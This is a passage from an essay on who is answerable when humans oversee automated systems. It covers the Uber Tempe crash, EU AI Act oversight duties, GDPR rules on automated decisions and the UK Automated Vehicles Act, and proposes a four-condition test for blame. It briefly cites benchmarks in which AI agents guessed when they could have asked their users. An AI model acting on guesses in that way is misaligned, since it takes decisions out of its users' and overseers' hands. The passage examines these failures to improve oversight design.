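Tracing fits this case better than Matthias's responsibility gap. The gap fits poorly because Uber was testing unfinished software and had good reason to expect failures, even if it couldn't predict this one. Under tracing, Vasquez could do almost nothing in the last second, but her responsibility goes back to her decision to look at her phone, and Uber's goes back to its decision to rely on a single operator.

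Elish discussed the crash before the NTSB published its final report, when it was still unclear what Vasquez had been looking at. The later findings make Vasquez a poor example of someone who couldn't have prevented the harm. But her blame doesn't reduce Uber's. Uber had made most of the decisions that left a pedestrian's life dependent on her attention, yet she was the only one to face criminal charges.

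### How the public shares out blame

Experiments suggest that the public tends to focus blame on the driver. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave people hypothetical cases in which a car with shared control killed a pedestrian. When only the person or the machine made an error, participants blamed the one that made it, but they blamed the machine less when both did.

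In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people make allowances for how hard it is to take over suddenly. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but they still blamed mainly the driver. This is close to what Elish describes, and there was no press coverage to influence the participants.

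People reading short descriptions may judge differently from a jury that hears weeks of evidence. Still, the results are a reason to set duties by law in advance, because companies have less incentive to fix the design if they can expect the public to blame the driver.

### Who has which duty under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. These rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Most coding agents fall outside this category.

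Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The second duty fills a gap in the original proposal. In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) noted that the draft mentioned competence, training and authority only in its introductory recitals and placed no matching obligation on the companies using the systems. Without that obligation, a provider could build a good override button and an employer could still forbid staff to press it.

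The Act doesn't set the share of errors an overseer must catch, and these two articles don't specify who must compensate a victim. The articles were due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

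### When a human step doesn't count

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

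Under EU regulators' guidelines, a company can't avoid these rules by having an employee click "approve" on every result. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), explains that a decision still counts as solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's results without any real influence on them. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

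In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender's choice depends heavily on it. A company that produces a recommendation therefore can't always claim that the person at the end of the process made the decision, because it may in effect have been made before the case reached them.

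An auditor can't easily tell from one case whether a reviewer had real influence, since agreeing with the machine may be right. Lazcoz and de Hert therefore recommend examining the pattern over many cases. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Like the low rejection rate for Claude Code's permission requests, that figure doesn't by itself show carelessness. An auditor has to find out whether the officers overruled the system in the cases it got wrong.

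### When a driver becomes responsible again

The UN's technical rules for automated lane keeping leave open who is legally responsible while a car waits for its driver to take over. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 answers this for criminal law. It distinguishes the "user-in-charge", a person who could drive but isn't doing so, from the "authorised self-driving entity", the company that answers for how the car drives itself. Responsibility returns to the person in these steps:

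1. While an authorised self-driving feature is in control, the user-in-charge has immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives, for example if it runs a red light. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance and children's seat belts.
2. The car issues a transition demand, which starts a transition period. The person must be likely to notice the demand, and the period must be long enough for them to prepare and take control.
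3. During this period the car must continue to drive itself safely and legally. The immunity continues unless the person takes control.
4. If the person takes over, they are the driver again, with a driver's usual duties.
5. If they don't take over in time, the immunity ends anyway. The car must still deal safely with the situation, for instance by stopping.

Step 5 could create a crumple zone, because the person becomes answerable for a car they aren't controlling. Whether that is fair depends on how long the transition period lasts, since the slowest drivers in simulator studies needed more than 20 seconds to take over. The Act gives the person some protection by requiring enough time, and the company remains responsible for what the car does if nobody takes over.

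A separate 2018 law covers compensation. If an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to wait for a dispute about blame to end. The new system isn't fully in force yet, and in 2025 the government said it was aiming for the second half of 2027.

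### Can oversight rules protect a bad system?

All these laws assume that a person will get the chance to intervene, and an operator can't be responsible for resolving a case that never reached them. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists as flawed the assumption that systems will hand control to a person in unusual situations. Many systems can't reliably assess their own limits. Even one that detects high uncertainty may carry on if its designers gave it no explicit way to pass the case to someone. The benchmarks in which agents guessed when they could have asked support this concern.

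The EDPS also describes reviewers who received cases but could do little about them. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers could officially override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment, staff were supposed to review each notice, but their targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many went out without a proper check.

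In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compares 41 such policies with research on how people use these algorithms. He concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies can make matters worse by giving false reassurance. A government can adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person has the final say, and if it goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the officials who chose the algorithm. Green proposes that agencies show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that their form of oversight works, and then seek public approval, before relying on either.

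Lazcoz and de Hert accept that people often fail to correct a machine, but they see two other reasons to involve people. One is contestability, because someone affected by a decision needs a person who can hear their side and change the result. The other is accountability, because an organisation that must show how its staff influence decisions can't simply blame the software.

The right to contest a decision is useful even if reviewers are no better than the machine at the same task, because the people affected can supply information the system never had. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 50 people a benefit. A tired official who must approve every result before it takes effect might catch 5 of these errors. If 20 of the 50 appeal with new documents, a second official might reverse 15 of the refusals. But 35 people would still go without the benefit, 30 of them because they didn't appeal,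 so a right to contest can't excuse a high error rate.

This reply works for appeals to someone who can change the decision, but Green's objection still stands for routine approval, where the reviewer usually sees only what the machine supplies. If a named official lacks the power to change a result, the applicant gains only someone to complain to. Lazcoz and de Hert largely agree, since they also say that human intervention won't work without wider governance and want organisations to demonstrate that it is meaningful.

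In May 2026 the EDPS turned its analysis into a self-assessment for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It asks whether operators can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, whether each shift has a maximum workload, and whether staff have other tasks at the same time. It also calls for institutions to look for the underlying causes of a failure instead of a scapegoat. The checklist isn't a formal test of legal compliance.

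The checklist also states that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly shouldn't go into use until its designers have dealt with the risks. This makes sense for a system whose errors people keep having to correct. It makes less sense for an agent that asks what its user wants, because frequent questions may result from vague requests rather than a fault in the agent.

### Four conditions for answering for a decision

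These arguments and cases suggest a practical test. A person can fairly be held responsible for how they resolved a pause only if they had knowledge, time, authority and a real alternative. Knowledge, authority and a real alternative come from Matthias's account of control, and authority is the workplace form of being free to decide. Time is necessary because a person can't use the other three without it.

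To be responsible for a decision, a person must have been able to find out what mattered to it. The Therac-25 technicians couldn't tell that the machine had already delivered a dose. An operator who could have opened the job's record with one click but didn't bother does meet this condition.

The AEPD gives the example of a reviewer with too little time, who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. That means reading about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour day, so their signature shows only that they received a report.

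The person must have the authority to change the result. As an example of someone without it, the AEPD describes a prison officer who sees an algorithm's prediction that an inmate will reoffend but cannot change the prediction or the judge's decision based on it.

The person needs a real alternative to approving, so refusing has to be possible in practice as well as on the screen. The Robodebt staff could in theory have held back a doubtful notice, but their targets discouraged it. An agent's user may have a "refuse" button that discards two hours of work, with no way to correct the one wrong step.

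The same person must meet all four conditions at once. If a specialist has the knowledge and a manager has the authority, but they never discuss the case, neither can fully answer for it. Different parties control each condition, as the table shows.

| Condition | What the provider controls | What the deployer controls | What the operator controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Which facts and doubts the hand-off includes | Training and access to records | Whether they read and check them |
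| Time | How early the system pauses, and what it does while waiting | Staffing and the number of cases per shift | Whether they stay attentive |
| Authority | Whether the software lets a person override or stop it | Who has permission to do so | Whether they use it or pass the case on |
| Real alternative | Whether there are options besides yes and no | Whether staff suffer for refusing | Whether they choose a better option when there is one |

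If a condition is missing, responsibility shifts towards whoever controlled it. In Tempe, Vasquez had the authority and the means to brake, and would probably have had enough knowledge and time if she had been watching. She therefore can't avoid blame by saying she had too little time at the last second. Uber controlled how likely one person was to stay attentive and what would happen if she didn't, so it is responsible for those choices.

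The user who approved the 201st request on the cluster has a better excuse, because the job list showed no owners and the company had let requests pile up. The user could still have refused or asked who owned the job, and so bears some responsibility, but most of it belongs to the people who designed and ran the approval process. If an earlier screen had named the colleague as the owner, the user would bear more of it.

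The test concerns blame, and a court may apply other rules. An insurer may have to pay even if nobody is at fault, and an employer can be liable for a careless employee who met all four conditions. But the test affects what an organisation should record. "Approved by user" doesn't show whether the user considered the decision or clicked by reflex. An entry such as "user clicked approve after two seconds; owner not shown; 201st request today" would let an investigator see which condition was missing and who could have supplied it.
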